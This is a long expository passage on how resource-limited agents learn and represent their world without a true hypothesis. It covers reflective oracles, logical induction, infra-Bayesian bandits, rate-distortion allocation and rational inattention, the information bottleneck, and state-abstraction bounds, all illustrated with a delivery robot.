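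A learner with no true hypothesis may also get causal structure wrong, even when it predicts well. Suppose it considers only two explanations of why umbrellas and wet streets go together: umbrellas make streets wet, or wet streets make people open umbrellas. Either explanation can predict one from the other very well, although rain is the cause of both open umbrellas and wet streets. But a learner that settles on the first will wrongly expect handing out umbrellas to make a street wet.

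Choosing actions is harder than forecasting because the bound covers only what the learner observes. A delivery robot that always uses the ramp may predict how long each trip takes to the second and still be badly wrong about the lift. Demski and Garrabrant note that the known proofs that AIXI acts well all assume realizability. One assumes that the world is a random draw from the Solomonoff prior, which makes the result true almost by definition. Another concerns a version of AIXI that uses Thompson sampling, which means it picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its belief and acts on it for a while. This version eventually does as well as possible, provided the world behaves like some program in its hypothesis space.

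Learning theorists have tried to extend the forecasting guarantee to actions through agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about the world and only requires the learner to do nearly as well as the best strategy in some list. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) reviews the results. The approach works when the list is short, but in reinforcement learning it usually takes an impractical amount of data. Even for plain prediction, some natural problems are easy to learn with realizability and intractable without it.

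### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage described this difficulty in 1954, before the study of embedded agents began, in The Foundations of Statistics, the book that gave Bayesian decision theory its classic axioms. He contrasted two proverbs. To follow "look before you leap" to the letter, a person would have to list every way the world might turn out and choose one plan for a whole lifetime. Savage thought this absurd, and remarked that nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. The other proverb, "you can cross that bridge when you come to it", is closer to what people do.

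Savage's theory is meant for a "small world", a decision simplified until the agent can consider every possible outcome of each option before choosing. His example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. This decision needs only two states, "good" and "rotten", though each covers countless states of what Savage called the grand world and later writers call the large world. The cook can easily apply Bayes' theorem within the small world. But Savage had no rule for choosing the small world, and thought it a matter of judgement and experience. The coin learner applies Bayes' theorem perfectly to a badly chosen small world, and can't use the theorem to discover that the choice was bad.

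### Agents that learn about each other

When several agents learn about one another, assuming realizability can be inconsistent as well as unrealistic. Suppose Alice and Bob play matching pennies repeatedly. Each shows heads or tails, and Alice wins if the coins match, while Bob wins if they differ. Each believes that the other either always shows heads or always shows tails. Given her belief, Alice's best strategy is to see what Bob shows first and match it from then on. But Bob's hypothesis space doesn't include this strategy. He could add it, but his best reply to the longer list might be a strategy that Alice has not considered.

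The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised this problem in 1993. A player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give positive probability to what the other players will actually do. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best strategies for players who are unsure which strategy in the class they face.

It is easy to find a small class of strategies that contains a best reply to each of its members. One example, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until some fixed round and defect from then on, or defect permanently as soon as anyone defects earlier. But this class fits only a single game whose rules everyone knows. The class of all strategies is too large for any useful prior to cover. The class of computable strategies also fails, because the best reply for a player who considers all of them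 possible is not computable. This is why two AIXI agents fall outside each other's hypothesis spaces.

If Alice predicts Bob by running his program, and his program predicts Alice by running hers, neither ever finishes. Reflective oracles avoid this problem. Alice instead asks the oracle questions such as "Does Bob's program output heads with probability above 1/2?" If the answer is yes, she asks about 3/4, and if no, about 1/4. Each answer halves the range, so she can find the probability as precisely as she likes without running Bob's program.

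Bob's program may use the same oracle, which could create a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether its own output is more likely to be heads than tails, and then do the opposite, so any definite answer would be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly the one in the query. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs heads half the time. The true probability of heads is then exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed.

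*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used this device to build a class of environments that can contain Bayesian agents as powerful as the learner. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues found that this work had not fully solved the problem as Kalai and Lehrer posed it, and they corrected and extended the result in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). Their class contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. In a known game that repeats forever, Bayesian players who draw their beliefs from this class come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player could gain by being the only one to switch strategy. In an unknown game, players who use Thompson sampling do the same.

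Wyeth and colleagues show that suitable oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of approximations that converges to them, but nobody can tell how good any given approximation is. Agents with such an oracle are also logically omniscient, which no real agent is. All the players have to consult the same oracle. When several sets of mutual expectations would be consistent, the oracle's output settles which one everybody holds, so the players avoid some of the coordination that real agents would have to manage without it. Kosoy and Pathak still consider the search for a general and natural class an open problem.

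### Agents that also predict themselves

Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence, a 2025 framework by Meulemans and colleagues, builds on reflective oracles. Its agents predict their own actions and treat what they learn about themselves as evidence about similar agents. The framework's prior favours universes with short descriptions. If describing an agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000, but describing two copies takes little more than 1,000 because the second description only has to refer to the first. The prior thus gives extra weight to universes in which other agents resemble the learner. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior there is always some mutual information between an agent's policy and its environment.

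Because these agents have a grain of truth, their behaviour in games with each other approaches what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs. This result is weaker than it may sound because, although experience corrects an agent's beliefs about the actions it takes, the agent may never find out that it was wrong about an action it never tried. The framework also restores realizability by making the hypothesis space enormous, so it describes an ideal for embedded agents rather than a method a small one could use.

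### Beliefs that nobody can cheaply exploit

Mathematical reasoning is a clear example of learning without a true hypothesis. A reasoner might start with probabilities for all mathematical sentences and rule out possibilities as proofs come in. No computable set of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a rich enough theory, so every possible starting point is wrong. Demski and Garrabrant report that the reasoner's beliefs then swing back and forth without settling, much as the coin learner's do.

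*Logical Induction* replaces the hypotheses with traders, which buy and sell shares in mathematical sentences. A share is worth one dollar if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell a share. Every day a slow process of deduction proves a few more theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that can lose only a limited amount can make unlimited profits by trading at the reasoner's prices. The traders include every strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

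The coin example shows what this achieves if the tosses are replaced by claims that certain digits of pi are even, with digits so remote that no efficient method can predict them. A reasoner with the two wrong hypotheses would spend long stretches offering shares at about 67 cents or 33 cents. A trader could sell at the high price and buy at the low one, making about 17 cents a share on average. The trader needs no theory of the digits of pi. It only has to detect when the price is wrong and can stay out of the market otherwise, whereas a Bayesian hypothesis needs a probability for everything. Because a logical inductor can't lose money this way forever, its price for such claims has to approach 50 cents.

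*Logical Induction* also gives a program that produces such prices. It combines all the efficient traders, each with a budget, into one large trading firm. On day $n$ it searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, whatever turns out to be true, so the firm's total gain always stays below one dollar. Suitable prices exist because a trader's orders must change smoothly with the price. If a trader would buy at 40 cents and sell at 60, somewhere in between it does neither. The smoothness requirement also prevents a paradox with sentences such as "my price today is below 50 cents". The price of that sentence settles close to 50 cents, and the traders can't distinguish prices finely enough to profit from the tiny difference.

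The no-exploitation rule gives the inductor several properties that the coin learner lacks. Its probabilities converge, and in the limit they are consistent with each other. If the inductor keeps giving a series of claims a probability near 80%, and the share of those claims that are true settles, that share will be near 80%. The inductor also learns patterns before it can prove them. For example, if a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the inductor will come to expect one of those three outputs for each new input, even if no proof covers every input at once. It will do so long before anyone could finish running the program.

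These guarantees hold only in the long run. No computable rule can give the day by which each provable sentence will have a high probability, because such a rule would let a computer decide what is provable, which is impossible. The algorithm is also extremely inefficient, and it doesn't choose actions or decide what to think about. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld and Demski, 2023) takes a related approach to choosing actions. Its agent tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those that deliver the high rewards they predict. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that, among agents that can read each other's code, an agent could assign a probability to whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate, and revise it while the search for a proof continues.

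### Hypotheses that leave things open

In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop in 2020, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it is true if the real distribution is anywhere in the set. An ordinary hypothesis about a coin gives an exact probability for every series of tosses, whereas an infra-Bayesian one can be as loose as "heads has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 on every toss". That is true of a fair coin, and would stay true if someone changed the coin's bias within those limits after each toss. A small agent may be able to store a true hypothesis of this kind about a world it could never describe in full.

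An agent that gives no probabilities to some possibilities cannot average over them, so it ranks its options by their worst case. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this type. In one test it chose between two slot machines. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process reset both probabilities every round. The agent always played the second machine, which guaranteed it an average of at least 0.4. It would not have switched even if the first had kept paying better, because the process might have lowered the first machine's probability after the switch.

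In another test, one machine paid out with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent had to learn which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also had some chance of losing the agent 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6, and a Bayesian agent with the right prior did equally well. A Bayesian agent that put the chance of a risky world at 1% had a median regret of 609.6. But when 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent kept avoiding a machine that was nearly always harmless, so its regret was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior. Both kinds of agent considered safe and risky worlds, so the experiment shows the harm of a very bad prior, not of a missing hypothesis. The problems were also tiny, with a handful of outcomes and no need to plan ahead.

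The theory of learning with such hypotheses is furthest along for "bandits", problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) replaced the single distribution of an ordinary bandit with a set. An adversary secretly picks a hypothesis $h^*$ from a list that the learner knows. In each round the learner chooses an arm $x$, the adversary chooses any distribution that $h^*$ allows for that arm, and the learner sees an outcome $y$ and earns a reward $r(x,y)$. The best average reward that $h^*$ guarantees is

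$$V^* = \max_{x}\; \min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Regret over $T$ rounds is $T\,V^*$ minus the learner's expected total reward. For a large class of these problems, regret grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the average regret per round.

This is a guarantee about actions, which plain Bayesian learning could not give without realizability, but it sets a lower standard. The learner only has to match the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees, even if the world allows much more. Some realizability is still needed, because the list must contain a true hypothesis. Vaguer hypotheses make this requirement easier to meet, but they can guarantee less. For example, "anything may happen" is true of every world, but it guarantees only the lowest possible reward.

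Computation time is another obstacle. Kosoy and Pathak found a fast algorithm for one family of these bandits, in which the arms and outcomes are points in a ball (in any number of dimensions) and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. Small changes to the family, such as letting the outcomes fill a many-dimensional triangle instead of a ball, make the problem NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also solve many other problems that appear to have none. In another example, an agent that knew the true hypothesis could easily find the best arm, but learning to play well is still intractable.

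The algorithm keeps a rough guess of which average outcomes are possible and plays the arm with the best guaranteed reward under that guess. It enlarges the guess only when the outcomes stray too far outside it, and the number of these corrections grows only logarithmically with $T$. If the adversary never uses some of the freedom that the true hypothesis allows, the algorithm never learns about that freedom, but this doesn't increase its regret.

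## How to divide a limited capacity by what matters

An agent that cannot record everything about its world has to choose which errors to accept. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, formalizes this choice by giving the fewest bits a representation needs to keep the average severity of its errors within a set limit.

Suppose a delivery robot has to record which of 1,000 doors are open, and each door is as likely to be open as shut. A perfect record takes 1,000 bits. With only 500 bits, the robot could record half the doors and guess the rest, and it would get about 250 wrong on average. It would do better with a prepared list of $2^{500}$ patterns of open and shut doors, spread out so that nearly every possible pattern is close to one on the list. The robot would find the listed pattern closest to the actual one and store its position in the list, which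 takes 500 bits. With a good list, the stored pattern is wrong about little more than 110 doors.

Let $X$ be the thing the agent represents and $\hat{X}$ its representation. The distortion $d(x,\hat{x})$ is the cost of the difference between them, and $D$ is the highest average distortion the agent will accept. The fewest bits it can manage with are

$$R(D) \;=\; \min_{p(\hat{x}\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat{X})]\,\le\,D} I(X;\hat{X})$$

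Here $I(X;\hat{X})$ is the mutual information, the number of bits the representation carries about the thing. The minimum is over every rule $p(\hat{x}\mid x)$ for assigning representations to things, including random rules. If each wrong door counts as a distortion of 1, keeping the average distortion to 0.11 per door requires half a bit per door.

The formula works for any distortion measure, and the choice of measure determines what is relevant. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, give the example of recorded speech. A transcript contains far fewer bits than the sound. If only the words matter, the transcript has no distortion, but it is useless to someone who wants to recognise the speaker. Tishby and colleagues regard the need to choose a measure first as the main problem with rate-distortion theory, since an arbitrary measure means an arbitrary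 choice of what to notice. For an agent with a goal, a natural measure is the reward it loses by acting on the representation instead of the truth.

### Four objects and six bits

Suppose the robot has to cross a lobby containing a seated visitor, a trolley, a chair and a paper cup. Each object has shifted left or right of its usual place, independently of the others. The shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one metre, and so a variance of 1. The penalty per square metre of squared error is 64 for the visitor, 16 for the trolley, 4 for the chair and 0.25 for the cup. The robot has 6 bits in total for the four positions.

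For a quantity with a bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution and variance $\sigma^2$, the smallest average squared error possible with $b$ bits is $\sigma^2 2^{-2b}$, as TU Berlin's *Gaussian Rate-Distortion and Reverse Waterfilling* sets out. Each bit divides the squared error by four, and so halves the typical error. If object $i$ has cost $w_i$ and receives $b_i$ bits, the total loss is

$$L = \sum_i w_i\,\sigma_i^2\,2^{-2b_i}$$

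Giving each object 1.5 bits divides every squared error by 8, for a loss of 84.25/8, or about 10.5. Giving all 6 bits to the visitor would lead to a loss of about 20.3, nearly all of it from the trolley and the chair. The best division is 3 bits for the visitor, 2 for the trolley, 1 for the chair and none for the cup. The first three objects then add 1 each to the loss and the cup adds 0.25, for a total of 3.25.

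To derive this division, consider a small extra amount of capacity for object $i$. It lowers the loss at a rate of $(2\ln 2)\,w_i\sigma_i^2\,2^{-2b_i}$ per bit. If this rate were higher for the visitor than for the trolley, the robot could gain by moving capacity from the trolley to the visitor. In the best division the rate is therefore the same for every object that has any bits, which means that $w_i\sigma_i^2\,2^{-2b_i}$ equals some common threshold $\theta$. Solving for the bits gives

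$$b_i = \max\!\left(0,\;\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{w_i\,\sigma_i^2}{\theta}\right)$$

The threshold is whatever makes the bits add up to the capacity. If all four objects shared the 6 bits, $\theta$ would be about 0.71 and the cup would get −0.75 bits. Since that is impossible, the cup gets zero and the other three share the 6 bits, which makes $\theta$ equal to 1. Engineers call this method reverse water-filling. They picture each object as a column of height $w_i\sigma_i^2$ standing in water of depth $\theta$. The part of a column under water is the loss that remains, and a column that is entirely under water gets no bits. The same calculation gives the best division for other capacities:

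| Capacity in bits | Visitor | Trolley | Chair | Cup | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 84.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12.25 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.25 |
| 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 13 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |

With 6 bits, the robot's model leaves out the cup, so the robot acts as if the cup were always in its usual place, wherever it actually is. Errors about the cup still add to the loss, but giving the cup a whole bit would reduce the loss by less than 0.19, while taking that bit from the chair would increase it by 3. The cup is worth representing only when the robot has more than 9 bits.

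Because the rule contains a logarithm, large differences in importance lead to small differences in bits. The visitor matters 16 times as much as the chair but gets only two more bits. The rule also multiplies importance by variance, so an object gets fewer bits when the robot already knows its position well. If the visitor's seat were bolted to the floor and the robot knew its position to within a centimetre, the visitor would get no bits despite mattering most. The trolley and the chair would get more, and even the cup would get a third of a bit.

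When objects move together, the robot first has to find combinations of them that vary independently, then apply the rule to those. Suppose two chairs in the lobby have a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.8, errors about either have a weight of 1, and the robot has a single bit. It should use the whole bit for how far the pair has moved and none for the distance between the chairs, which gives a loss of 0.65. The best model therefore represents the two chairs as one object. If the robot treated them as unrelated and gave each half a bit, the loss would be 1.

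Engineers use the same rule to shrink large language models. *SPECTRA* (2026) applies it to the numbers a model stores about the text it has already read. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with an average of one bit per number, the rule kept about 768 of 1,024 components. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) shows that there is no real added difficulty when errors in some quantities matter more than errors in others, because the engineer can rescale each quantity until an error of one unit matters equally in all of them. Practical methods fall a little short of the theoretical limit. In one that *RateQuant* (2026) examines, each bit divides the error by about 3.5 instead of 4.

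### Rational inattention

The economist Christopher Sims applied these ideas to people in *Implications of rational inattention* (2003). Consumers and firms often respond late and unevenly to news that anyone could look up. Economists had explained this by the costs of changing prices or plans, but Sims proposed that it happens because people have a limited capacity for processing information. Each person has one budget of bits to divide among everything they are unsure about, and their goals determine the best way to divide it.

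In *Rational Inattention*, Sims (2006) considers a person who must decide how much of their wealth to spend now and how much to save, without knowing exactly how much they have. Someone who knew the amount would spend half. Sims lets wealth range from 0 to 1, with larger amounts more likely, and penalizes the person for gathering information about it. The best plan is then to spend 0.4 about 72% of the time and one of a few smaller amounts otherwise. A person following this plan would seem to ignore most changes in their wealth and occasionally change their spending suddenly.

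The person's attitude to risk affects which amounts of wealth they distinguish. If running out of money in either period would be a disaster, they should use their capacity to tell low amounts apart and distinguish high ones only roughly. Someone indifferent to risk who would rather spend now than later only needs to know enough to avoid spending more than they have.

Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in a review that is also called *Rational Inattention*, describe a manager who sets a price without knowing the firm's costs exactly. The ideal price changes by $a$ per cent when costs change by one per cent. Costs have variance $\sigma^2$, a squared pricing error costs $r$, and information costs $\lambda$ per nat (a unit of about 1.44 bits). On average, the manager's price moves by a fraction $\xi$ of the ideal change, where

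$$\xi = \max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{\lambda}{2\,r\,a^2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is the rule from the lobby, with $ra^2$ as the cost of an error and $\lambda/2$ as the threshold, except that the manager buys information at a fixed price instead of dividing a fixed amount. If a manager priced four separate products whose costs mattered as much as the four objects in the lobby, and information cost 2 per nat, the four prices would move by 98%, 94%, 75% and 0% of the ideal change. The theory can therefore explain why a firm reacts quickly to some news and hardly at all to other news. A firm's own circumstances usually vary more than the economy as a whole, so its managers give them more attention.

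### The information bottleneck

Often nobody can write down the right distortion measure. Nobody knows exactly which features of a sound human hearing depends on, for example. Tishby and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing a second variable $Y$ that the agent wants to know about. The best representation is the one that minimises

$$I(X;\hat{X}) \;-\; \beta\, I(\hat{X};Y)$$

The first term counts the bits the representation keeps about $X$, and the second counts the bits it keeps about $Y$. $\beta$ sets how many bits of storage a bit about $Y$ is worth. When $\beta$ is zero, the best representation is the same for every value of $X$, and as $\beta$ grows the representation becomes more detailed. For speech, $Y$ might be the transcript or the speaker's identity, and the two choices lead to different representations of the same sound.

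In a minute of sound, the robot that listens for a stalled lift may record millions of bits about footsteps, voices and the ventilation, but only 0.17 bits, on average, about whether the lift has stalled. It can keep all 0.17 bits by noting only whether the lift hummed.

The method yields its own distortion measure. The distortion from representing $x$ by $\hat{x}$ is the average number of bits a forecaster of $Y$ would lose by using the probabilities that $\hat{x}$ implies instead of those that $x$ implies. For example, the probability of a stall after two silent minutes is one half. If the robot stores those minutes under a label that implies one third, it loses 0.085 bits. It loses nothing by giving the same label to situations that imply the same probabilities for $Y$.

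Information about $Y$ may still be worthless to the agent. If the ramp is slower than even a stalled lift, the agent should take the lift whatever its condition, but a bottleneck with that condition as $Y$ would still store bits about it. The designer could choose "which route is faster" as $Y$, but the method would still treat a mistake that loses a minute like one that loses an hour. It also assumes that the agent knows the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$, and Tishby and colleagues set aside learning that distribution as a separate problem.

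Researchers have used the information bottleneck to work out which features of a moving scene a fly's visual neuron responds to. Tishby and others also proposed that it explains how deep neural networks learn, with each layer discarding irrelevant detail. *Neural spikes as rare events* (2023) reports that later work disputed this explanation because the original results depended on the particular set-up. The dispute is about what trained networks do and does not affect the mathematics of the best summary.

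### Choosing what to learn

Both theories so far assume the agent already has good probabilities for the things it represents. Dilip Arumugam and Benjamin Van Roy extended the approach to agents that are still learning, beginning with *Deciding What to Learn* (2021). A learner usually tries to find the best action, but finding it may take far more information than the learner can ever collect.

Suppose a slot machine has 1,024 levers whose average payouts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Identifying the best lever takes 10 bits of information. If the agent instead picks ten levers at random and looks for the best of those, it needs only 3.3 bits, and the lever it finds will pay about 0.91 on average. The agent earns about 0.09 less per round than it would with the best lever, but it doesn't have to try the other 1,014.

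Arumugam and Van Roy use rate-distortion theory to find the best target of this kind. The thing to represent is the agent's environment, the representation is an action, and the distortion is the squared shortfall in reward, judged by the agent's current beliefs. After every round the agent updates its beliefs and recomputes the target. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, prove a bound on the expected regret of an agent that learns in this way. With $T$ rounds, $|\mathcal{A}|$ levers and a capacity of $R$ nats,

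$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,|\mathcal{A}|\,T\,R}\;+\;T\sqrt{\mathcal{D}(R)}$$

where $\mathcal{D}(R)$ is the smallest average distortion that the capacity allows. The first term is the cost of learning the target, and it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The second is the cost of having settled for a simpler target, which the agent pays in every round for as long as it plays. More capacity raises the first term and lowers the second, so an agent with little time should aim lower than one with plenty.

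In simulations with ten levers, agents that put a moderate penalty on information settled on the best lever sooner than ordinary Thompson sampling agents, which always pursue the best action. This happened only when the shortfall they tolerated was smaller than the gap between the two best levers. In another simulation, the agent began with different expectations for three levers. As the penalty rose, it stopped using the worst lever and then the middle one, much as the robot drops the cup and then the chair from its model when its capacity shrinks.

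Arumugam and Van Roy later applied the same idea to world models. The agent learns a simplified MDP, and the distortion is the error that the simplification causes in predictions of future reward. The agent can therefore leave out details that don't affect those predictions without adding distortion. The regret bound has a similar form. Arumugam and colleagues note that nobody had tested the method in experiments, because computing the best simplification takes too long.

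### Bits and the cost of computing

Critics object that a limit in bits doesn't account for computation. A robot needs only one bit to store whether the number of open doors in a building is even, but it has to check every door to find out. The ideal record of 1,000 doors takes only 500 bits, but the robot would have to search a list of about $10^{150}$ entries to write it. Arumugam and colleagues limit how many bits of their learning agents' beliefs can influence the agents' actions, but they assume that the agents update those beliefs perfectly and have unlimited computation for planning. They call the last assumption implausible for both animals and large AI systems.

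Sims argues that bits measure the processing of freely available information, not the cost of an investigation. A drug company's chief executive might approve a clinical trial, ask a focus group to choose between two packages, or step outside to see whether it is raining. Each of these yields one bit if its two possible answers are equally likely beforehand.

Bits can also be a poor measure of effort in perception. In experiments, people find it much harder to tell 49 balls from 51 than 10 from 90, although the answer carries one bit in both cases. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) reports that several economists have criticised the standard measure for ignoring how similar the alternatives are. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) adds a second penalty for the effort of discovering how two things are related, which the standard measure does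 not fully capture. For example, whether two switches are in the same position carries one bit about the pair and none about either switch alone, but a person has to look at both to find out.

Maćkowiak and colleagues reply that the theory describes how agents end up behaving, and that agents need not solve its equations. A manager who reads hundreds of job applications a day works out once which lines matter and then uses that knowledge every time. Other habits may come from experience or evolution. They accept that the theory fits sudden, unfamiliar decisions less well, such as what to look at when the car in front bursts a tyre. They also treat the theory's measure of how much attention information takes as replaceable, because the prediction that people attend more to what matters more holds under most reasonable measures.

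The limit in bits still holds when computing power is scarce. No agent with 6 bits can lose less than 3.25 in the lobby, however fast it computes, and a slow one may lose more. Some evidence suggests that the limit between beliefs and actions can be tighter than the limit on perception. Arumugam and colleagues cite experiments in which mice could act only on differences of at least 20 to 30 degrees in the angle of a pattern, although recordings from visual areas of the mouse brain showed sensitivity to differences of 0.37 degrees.

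### How an agent could know the costs

The rule for dividing capacity takes the weights $w_i$ as given, but an agent that knows how much each object matters already knows a lot about its world. Moderate mistakes about the weights do little harm. If the robot gives errors about the chair a weight of 16 instead of 4, it moves some capacity to the chair and its loss rises from 3.25 to about 3.8. But if errors about the cup have a true weight of 64 and the robot doesn't know this, its loss is 67. It may notice the extra loss, but nothing in its model connects the loss with the cup.

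Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a similar risk in hiring. An employer with strong enough expectations about a group of applicants will accept or reject them without reading their applications. The theory doesn't require these expectations to be correct. If the employer wrongly expects a group to be unsuitable and rejects them all unread, it can't discover the mistake from their applications.

One reply is that an agent can measure how much each part matters. In *Radio*, Young (2025) does this for a language model by running it on sample text and calculating how much small changes in each group of parameters affect its output. Young then uses the same logarithmic rule to give each group between 0 and 8 bits. Compression changes how the model responds, so Young repeats the measurement and adjusts the bits until they stop changing. But Young starts with a complete model and compresses it,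 whereas an embedded agent never has a complete model of its world.

Arumugam and Van Roy's agents begin with uncertain beliefs and revise what they consider worth learning as evidence comes in. An agent that is unsure of a cost can use the average of the costs it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. If the robot gives a 1% chance to the cup's cost being 64, the average is 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1, so the cup still gets no bits. With a 2% chance, the average is 1.5 and the cup gets about a quarter of a bit. But the average covers only the possibilities in the robot's hypothesis space, so even a very dangerous cup gets no bits if none of the robot's hypotheses treats it as dangerous.

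## Which differences between situations an agent can ignore

A delivery robot that leaves a paper cup out of its model treats situations that differ only in the cup's position as the same. This is an example of state abstraction, in which an agent groups the states of its environment and plans as if each group were a single state. Rate-distortion theory deals with how much detail an agent can keep, while research on state abstraction deals with which details it can drop without choosing worse actions.

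Suppose a robot can be in 10 locations with 5 battery levels, a lamp on the wall shows one of 4 colours, and a door is open or shut. This makes 10 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 400 states. To plan, the robot needs the probability of each next state given each current state, which takes 400 × 400 = 160,000 numbers for each action. If the lamp's colour has no effect on the robot's movements, its battery, the door or its rewards, the robot can ignore the colour. That leaves 100 states and 10,000 numbers per action, and the best plan is exactly as good as before.

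Then someone asks the robot to report the lamp's colour. Four states that the robot could treat as one now require different reports. With only the 100-state model, the robot has to guess, and if the colours are equally common it is right a quarter of the time. If the person only wants to know whether the lamp is red, 200 states are enough. Whether a difference matters therefore depends on the task as well as the environment.

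### Criteria for merging states

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought the criteria that earlier researchers had used into one framework. The strictest criterion is that merged states must have the same dynamics and rewards. Two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ can share a group only if, for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s' \in G} P(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in G} P(s' \mid s_2,a)$$

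Two states meet this criterion if each action earns the same reward in both and has the same chance of leading to any given group from either one. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) also calls the criterion bisimulation. States that differ only in lamp colour meet it. The smaller model still predicts how the robot will move between groups, whatever action it takes, so it also works for any new task whose rewards depend only on the groups.

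A looser criterion is that merged states must have the same action values. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

Suppose a robot wants to reach a desk upstairs as quickly as possible, and the building has two lifts. Lift A always opens two minutes' drive from the desk. Lift B has doors on both sides, and is equally likely to open one minute or three minutes away. The average drive is therefore two minutes from either lift. If the robot's other options are also equally good in front of both lifts, its model can merge the two positions into one. The merged model still gives the right value for every action, although it gives the wrong odds of where the robot will come out.

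The robot can merge still more states if they only need to share their best action and that action's value. It could then ignore how far away the ramp is whenever the lift is the better choice. This preserves the best plan, but the model no longer shows how bad the alternatives are, which would matter if the lift broke down.

The loosest criterion groups states together if they share the same best action. A robot with five actions would never need more than five groups, however many states its world had. These groups are enough for listing what to do in each state, but they can lead to bad plans. Suppose the robot is at a junction where the left corridor takes two minutes and the right one takes one minute. At the end of either, the best action is to drive on, which takes one more minute on the left and nine on the right. If the robot merges the two ends because they share a best action,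 its model gives both the same remaining time, say five minutes. The right route then seems faster, at six minutes against seven, but it actually takes ten minutes and the left takes three.

Walsh, Li and Littman report in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that planning with merged states finds an optimal policy under every criterion in the framework except this last one. Their example is a grid world with four variables: the agent's two coordinates, a "Counter" and a "Color". The agent can raise the Counter or the Color, but neither helps it reach its goal. Raising the Counter always carries the same penalty, whereas the penalty for raising the Color depends on its current value. An agent that needs the correct value of every action can therefore drop the Counter but must keep the Color. If it needs only the best action and its value, it can drop both. Each has ten possible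 values, so dropping the Counter cuts the number of states by a factor of 10, and dropping both cuts it by a factor of 100. Requiring only the same best action lets the agent drop one of its coordinates too, and planning then fails.

### What approximate merging can cost

Two states rarely have exactly the same action values. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore let an agent merge states whose action values differ by at most a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and prove that

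$$V^*(s) - V^{\phi}(s) \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the value of starting in state $s$ and acting optimally, and $V^{\phi}(s)$ is the value of starting there and following the plan that is best in the merged model. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1.

The proof starts from the error that merging introduces, which is at most $\varepsilon$ at each time step. Since the value of an action includes the values of later states, these errors can add up to $\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The agent might overrate one action by this much and underrate another by as much, so it can lose up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in value from a single choice. It can make such a choice at every step, so the discounted losses can add up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

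With $\gamma = 0.95$, an agent that earned the highest reward at every step would have a value of 20. A tolerance of 0.01 guarantees a loss of no more than 8, and a tolerance of 0.025 guarantees nothing, because the bound reaches 20. Abel and colleagues also give a bound for merging states with similar dynamics and rewards:

$$V^*(s) - V^{\phi}(s) \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon\,\big[1+\gamma(|S|-1)\big]}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

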